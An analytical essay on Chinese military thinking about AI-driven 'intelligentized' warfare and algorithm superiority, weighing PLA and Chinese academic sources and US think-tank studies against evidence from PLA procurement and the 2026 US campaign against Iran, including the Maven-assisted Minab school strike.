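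The PLA's own theory of the forms of war has the opposite emphasis. It holds that the change in equipment is decisive and that organization will follow. Later the same month, another PLA Daily article, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* ("Grasping the moment and momentum of military intelligentization"), opened with a line from Friedrich Engels, who wrote that once armies use a technical advance, it changes the way they fight almost by force, often against their commanders' will.

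The two positions are compatible. New technology can push every military to reorganize, and some will do it much better than others. Better algorithms would then not be enough to win, because two militaries could get very different results from the same software.

*作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How can command skills meet the challenge of algorithms?"), published in PLA Daily on 3 December 2026, defends human judgement. It credits algorithms with calculating fast, recognising patterns and handling large amounts of information, but says that people understand complicated situations, grasp the nature of war, judge what is worth doing and take final responsibility. In June, PLA Daily had warned against a mechanical, absolute pursuit of "precise command", the ideal of using information technology and AI to direct forces exactly.

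The December article mixes a factual claim, that people understand a battle better than machines do, with a moral and political one, that a person should answer for a decision to kill. The answer to the factual question may change as AI improves, but better software does not settle the moral and political question. A supporter of algorithmic warfare can accept human responsibility and still think that the side with the better software will win, with its commanders approving most of what the software recommends.

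### A new form of war, or a better version of the old one

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, the two civilian scholars who expected AI to strengthen conventional deterrence, thought even successful military AI would not create a new form of war. In their 2020 article, they examined AI's effects on individual units, the networks that connect them and the course of a battle.

For individual units, they expected the largest saving to be in time. Training a qualified fighter pilot takes about five years and costs between $3 million and $11 million. Once engineers have trained a program to fly a drone, they can copy it to every drone of the same type. A military could then replace losses faster, although factories would still have to build the aircraft.

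Cheap drones would also make networks harder to destroy. Current forces depend on a few key assets, such as aircraft carriers and early-warning aircraft, while a swarm can keep fighting after losing some of its drones. Jia and Wang cited Lanchester's square law, a simple model in which a force's strength is proportional to the quality of its units times the square of their number.

Under Lanchester's square law, a swarm's strength grows with the square of its size, so 200 drones are four times as strong as 100 equally good ones and would destroy them with about 173 left (√(200² − 100²) ≈ 173). To break even, the smaller side would need software that made each of its drones four times as effective. The law assumes that every drone can attack any enemy drone, which real battles seldom allow, but it shows how hard it is for better algorithms to make up for smaller numbers.

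Jia and Wang argued that AI would speed up the OODA loop during a battle, but that the force as a whole would still depend on command centres, air bases and radar stations, which AI would not make much harder to destroy. They therefore called AI an "enabler" (赋能器) of informatized war. They saw it as one part of information technology and refused to rank it with gunpowder, machines or the computer. They preferred to call the result "informatized plus specialised intelligence".

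Jia and Wang also doubted that AI could take over strategy, because disputes between great powers often have no clear rules and not everything that affects a government's choice can become data. A program that finds correlations also may not identify causes. They criticised a 2016 article in the newspaper Guangming Daily for using AlphaGo's success to argue that AI would push informatized war towards an intelligentized form. They wrote that one famous case could not support this conclusion.

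PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) ("A brief analysis of how AI enables") says instead that AI is entering every stage of operations and deeply changing both the form of war and how wars are won. It uses the same word for what AI does, 赋能 ("enable"), as Jia and Wang, who also quoted the same line from Engels as the October article. Much of this dispute is therefore about how large a change must be to count as a new form of war.

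Jia and Wang's argument is partly out of date. They described AI as suited to tasks with clear limits and rules, such as Go or translation, but AI in 2026 can do much more open-ended work. Their point about bases and radar stations holds up better, because better software does not stop a missile from destroying a runway.

### How common the doubts are

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) looked for such doubts in a larger set of articles from CNKI, China's main database of academic journals. Bresnick used pairs of keywords to find articles published from 2020 to 2022, discarded irrelevant results based on their titles and abstracts, and read the remaining 130 in full. Of these, 59 (45%) discussed barriers to developing or using military AI and related technologies.

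Twenty of the 59 came from people at the PLA or its academies, 16 from the defence industry, 12 from civilian universities, and 11 from authors with other employers or none listed. Most of the experts Bresnick cites thought the United States was ahead, and one group at Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy". Most also thought new technologies could make war between great powers more likely, so Jia and Wang's more hopeful view is a minority one.

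The obstacles fall into seven groups: untrustworthy AI, data, network security, sensors, communications, standards, and testing. On trust, Bresnick lists eight examples of concerns about explaining a program's output, four about predicting its behaviour, three about reliability, two each about control and robustness, and one about bias. Because these are examples, they do not show what share of the 59 articles named each problem.

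The most specific complaints are about data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still kept some data on paper. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war for more than four decades and that its exercises were less intense than combat. Even a real battle might not solve this, because confusion and deception make the data hard to label correctly afterwards.

The sample may misrepresent how worried Chinese experts are. Censorship and fear for their careers probably kept some criticism out of print. To allow for this, Bresnick treated recommendations as signs of existing weaknesses, but an author can recommend better sensors without thinking the present ones are bad. Many of the authors also had no access to secret programmes.

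Several of the obstacles still appear in the 2026 texts.

| Obstacle in the 2020–2022 articles | In the 2026 texts |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy AI | Yes: Zeng and Zheng want officers to be able to trace a program's reasoning |
| Data | Yes, but the July report describes too much data at once, secrecy and misread terms |
| Network security | Partly: the engineers feared leaks of combat data |
| Sensors | Hardly: Zeng and Zheng want to connect sensors and do not complain about their quality |
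| Communications | Partly: Zeng and Zheng want tests with the links cut |
| Standards | Yes: they want common formats and interfaces |
| Testing | Yes: they call most current tests too easy |

Standards and testing are the clearest examples of lasting problems, because Zeng and Zheng describe both as unfinished. The complaint in the articles Bresnick sampled that AI can handle only narrow tasks is the most dated, because the sample ends a month after ChatGPT's release. Zeng and Zheng may have left sensors out of their 2026 complaints only because they were writing about software.

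## How outside analysts read the thesis and what the evidence shows

Foreign analysts read these articles to work out what the PLA will do. They disagree about whether the thesis is official, how much of it comes from American thinking, whether it would put machines in charge of killing, and whether the PLA's purchases and recent wars support it.

### Doctrine or commentary

Doctrine is the set of principles a military formally adopts for its commanders to follow. The PLA's nearest equivalent is its operational regulations, most of which are secret.

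In 2017, Kania found neither an agreed PLA theory of AI in war nor a formal PLA strategy for AI. She thought that technical officers and operational commanders probably held different views. Four years later, CNA found that the PLA still had no official understanding of intelligentized war, although the writers it studied already described such a war as a contest of algorithms.

However, China's leaders have officially endorsed military AI. CNA quotes Xi Jinping's report to the 2017 Party Congress. Stokes (2024) quotes two later Party texts in testimony to a US congressional commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*.

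| Date | Official text | What it says about AI in war |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Use AI in command decisions, in wargaming and planning, and in equipment |
| October 2017 | Xi's report to the Party Congress | Speed up military intelligentization |
| July 2019 | Defence white paper | Intelligentized war is "on the horizon" |
| 2020 | Party plenum | Develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together, with a goal for 2027 |
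| October 2022 | Xi's report to the Party Congress | Speed up "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" |

All five passages treat AI as something the PLA must acquire or prepare for. None mentions algorithm superiority or specifies what decides a war. In the 2022 report, the leadership also told the PLA to study the features and laws of informatized and intelligentized war, which suggests it did not think the matter was settled.

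Some senior figures have used stronger language. Kania reports that the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission wanted to use AI's "tremendous potential" in planning and command. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the commission's science and technology body, predicted a profound military revolution. These statements are more authoritative than a lecturer's essay in PLA Daily, but an officer can expect a revolution without believing that algorithms will matter more than ships and missiles.

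American analysts describe PLA doctrine as giving priority to information. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) write in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the doctrine makes success in every domain depend on "information dominance". They describe the PLA's "core operational concept" as multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps find weak points in the enemy's network of forces for the PLA to strike.

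On the public evidence, military AI is official policy, and "winning by algorithms" is an argument some officers make in support of it. Li Minghai could answer that better algorithms are now the way to achieve information dominance. That would be a reasonable extension of the doctrine, and a secret regulation may already contain it.

### American influence

PLA writers borrowed much of their vocabulary from the United States. They adopted the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. According to Kania, they also adapted American ideas about combining human and machine intelligence, apparently without settling on clear definitions. One Chinese defence expert extended Boyd's OODA loop to "OODA 2.0", in which machines gather and help to analyse information, to be followed by an AI-driven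 "OODA 3.0".

Kania nevertheless expected the PLA to take its own approach. It has a tradition of letting "technology determine tactics", which means basing how it fights on what new equipment can do. It also relies heavily on simulations and wargames, partly because it has little recent combat experience. And it has long looked for weapons that exploit particular American weaknesses. Kania thought it might, for example, use swarms of drones to overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences.

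She also cited a Soviet precedent. The United States led in information technology late in the Cold War, but Soviet theorists were the first to see how much it would change war. They developed the idea of a "reconnaissance-strike complex", which connects sensors directly to long-range weapons. A military that is behind in technology can therefore be ahead in working out how to use it.

Bassler and Noon, two analysts with ties to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), an American think tank, were less sure that China was doing anything new. They noted the parallel between "algorithmic warfare" and Robert Work's phrasing, and wondered whether the PLA was merely repeating American ambitions since the Cold War. They thought the two countries' efforts might end in parity. The most distinctive Chinese element they found was PLA theorists' desire for their commanders to dominate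 opposing commanders mentally by making better and faster decisions.

More recent evidence shows the PLA both imitating American projects and differing from them. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, reports that the PLA has requested large numbers of cheap drones, much like the Pentagon's Replicator programme, and networks that closely resemble an American project to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. But the PLA also wants software to follow international news, identify the political views of foreign populations, predict unrest and manipulate what an enemy perceives. The American decision-support projects the article describes are mainly for planning operations and managing forces.

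Similar projects are weak evidence of copying, because both militaries have more sensor data than their analysts can read and can buy similar technology. The borrowed vocabulary is better evidence. By 2026, however, the belief in algorithm superiority was common to both countries. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools helped American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", which is very close to what PLA authors mean by the term.

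### Who would make the decisions

Kania thought in 2017 that the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take humans out of the loop altogether. She had found relatively little discussion in PLA writing of the legal and ethical problems, and some PLA authors expected combat to outpace human thought. AI could also appeal to commanders who distrust their subordinates.

The same distrust could hold the PLA back. Its senior commanders like to keep authority for themselves, and better communications have encouraged "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥), in which a senior officer bypasses the levels in between to direct a small unit. Officers who are unwilling to delegate decisions to subordinates may also be unwilling to delegate them to software. The Party has its own reasons for caution. Shortly before Kania's report, the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots that had criticised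 the Party. Kania concluded that the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon.

Stokes, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which also published Kania's report, described a similar tension in 2024. PLA commanders might avoid AI because they cannot see how it reaches its conclusions and fear losing control of it. Alternatively, China's leaders might trust a machine they can program more than they trust people. Stokes did not think it was clear which attitude would prevail.

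He expected China's use of AI to depend on the kind of decision. China would probably use AI first to help disrupt an enemy's command systems, and then to control its own drones and plan battles. It would hesitate longer over political and strategic decisions, because the technology was immature and the Party insists on tight control, especially of nuclear weapons. At the time, no PLA weapon appeared to have meaningful AI-based autonomy, though China's official policy allowed for such weapons later.

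Most of the authors CNA studied also wanted humans to remain in command. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick suggested that centralized decision-making might even stop the PLA from making good use of software that only advises commanders. By contrast, Probasco and colleagues say in the *Wish List* study that the PLA sees such software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps.

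These predictions are easier to reconcile if the software replaces the judgement of subordinate commanders but not that of the generals above them. A general at headquarters could use it to plan a brigade's movements in detail and keep the final say, leaving the brigade commander little to decide. Command would then become both more centralized and more automated.

Keeping a human in the loop also does not guarantee that human judgement matters much. An officer who has 30 seconds to approve each target has formal authority but little chance to notice a mistake. The software would greatly influence the battle even though it never made a final decision.

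### What the PLA has tried to buy

CSET has warned that high-level plans are poor indicators of how AI develops in practice. Requests for proposals, in which a military describes what it wants and invites companies to bid, are better evidence of what it is willing to pay for.

*Wish List* draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Probasco and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of procurement documents. The model also translated them and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the translations against the original Chinese. They concentrated on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and mostly left robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later studies.

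Some of the PLA's requests look like parts of Li Minghai's argument. It wanted software to combine satellite images, radar and video into a single picture, and to help commanders set objectives and allocate resources. It also requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and software to sort events by time, place and circumstances and predict how they would develop.

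The last request is closest to Li's forecasting step. But the study's forecasting tools would use news, social media and business data to anticipate things like unrest, political tension and natural disasters, not an enemy's moves in battle.

Most targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, the early steps of the kill chain, where Maven also began. The PLA showed particular interest in the sea, where it wanted AI to recognise submarines from sonar data and to follow ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor. American submarines are hard for China to detect and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan, so even a modest improvement in detecting them would be valuable.

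The word "algorithm" in a request does not always mean AI. The requests about space were short, and the researchers often could not tell whether an "algorithm" was a program trained on data or an ordinary calculation of a satellite's orbit. They included the doubtful cases, so some of the software they describe may not use AI.

Most of the requests are also for small projects. Many had low budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system. The sample contains no secret documents. The researchers did not count requests by task, so the sample cannot be used to tell whether the PLA cares more about prediction than, for example, translation. They could not tell whether companies had delivered working products or whether the PLA had adopted any. The requests are no longer online, and the study quotes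 them without identifying the documents, so the quotations are hard for others to check.

In *China's AI Arsenal*, published the next month, the same three researchers went further and wrote that the PLA "is delivering". Their first example was a drone swarm still in development, which shows effort more than delivery. They were more cautious elsewhere. The war in Ukraine has shown that a military must also train drone operators, plan attacks and avoid destroying its own drones. The PLA also lacks much of the data it needs, such as the electronic signatures of radars and weapons. Still, they expected rapid experiments to teach the PLA something even when a system fails.

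The purchases support the view that the PLA considers AI important, and perhaps necessary, but they do not show that it considers algorithms enough to win. Many of the requests are for better sensors and data, which the algorithms need, and the PLA continues to buy ships and missiles.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that the total had reached 13,000 after a month. O'Connor doesn't estimate how many targets the two air forces would have struck without Maven, so it is unclear how much Maven contributed.

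The opening attack resembled the pre-emptive attacks Li Minghai had imagined, but it did not bring the quick victory he expected. Almost nine months later, Iran, now under Khamenei's son, was still striking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. In July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former US official, told Newsweek that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A government can use targeting software to find more missile launchers, but not to determine whether destroying them will make Iran give in.

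The United States had better military software than Iran and far stronger forces, and still did not win decisively. This is strong evidence against the claim that better algorithms are enough to win. The war provides much less evidence about whether algorithms can decide the outcome between well-matched opponents, because the two sides were not well matched. It also does not show that Maven was useless, since the campaign might have gone worse without it.

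Faster software can shorten the time a military takes to process information and decide, but not the missile's flight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a kill chain takes 40 minutes for processing and deciding and 20 minutes for the flight. Software that cuts the first part by 90% reduces it to four minutes. The whole chain then takes 24 minutes instead of 60, which makes it 2.5 times as fast. Even if the software needed no time, the chain would be only three times as fast, because the flight would still take 20 minutes.

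The number of targets can grow much more. A team working around the clock on one target at a time can process 36 a day at 40 minutes each, or 360 a day at four minutes each. If there are enough missiles, the campaign can strike ten times as many targets.

Working faster also increases the number of mistakes. If one target in a hundred is wrong, the slower team approves a wrong target about once every three days, while the faster team approves three or four a day. Each wrong strike arrives 36 minutes sooner, which leaves less time for someone to stop it.

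On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. In *Minab School Strike*, Shrivastav (2026) writes that at least 123 children were killed. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

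The basic error in the Minab school strike was in the data. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed, but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record. A Bloomberg investigation, which Shrivastav summarises, also blamed reliance on AI, a rushed targeting process and deep cuts to the teams that work to protect civilians.

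AI's part in the strike remains disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that a Pentagon investigation had found AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

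These accounts may all be partly right. Software can work as designed while the process around it fails, for example when a program recommends a target from an outdated record and an officer approves it. Former officials told Newsweek that the AI systems in the war had largely done what their programmers intended, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing practice can produce such errors faster, so Lewis thought checking the results afterwards mattered most. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) likewise concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. That could be especially hard for the PLA if it uses AI to make up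 for officers it does not trust, because those same officers would have to question the AI.
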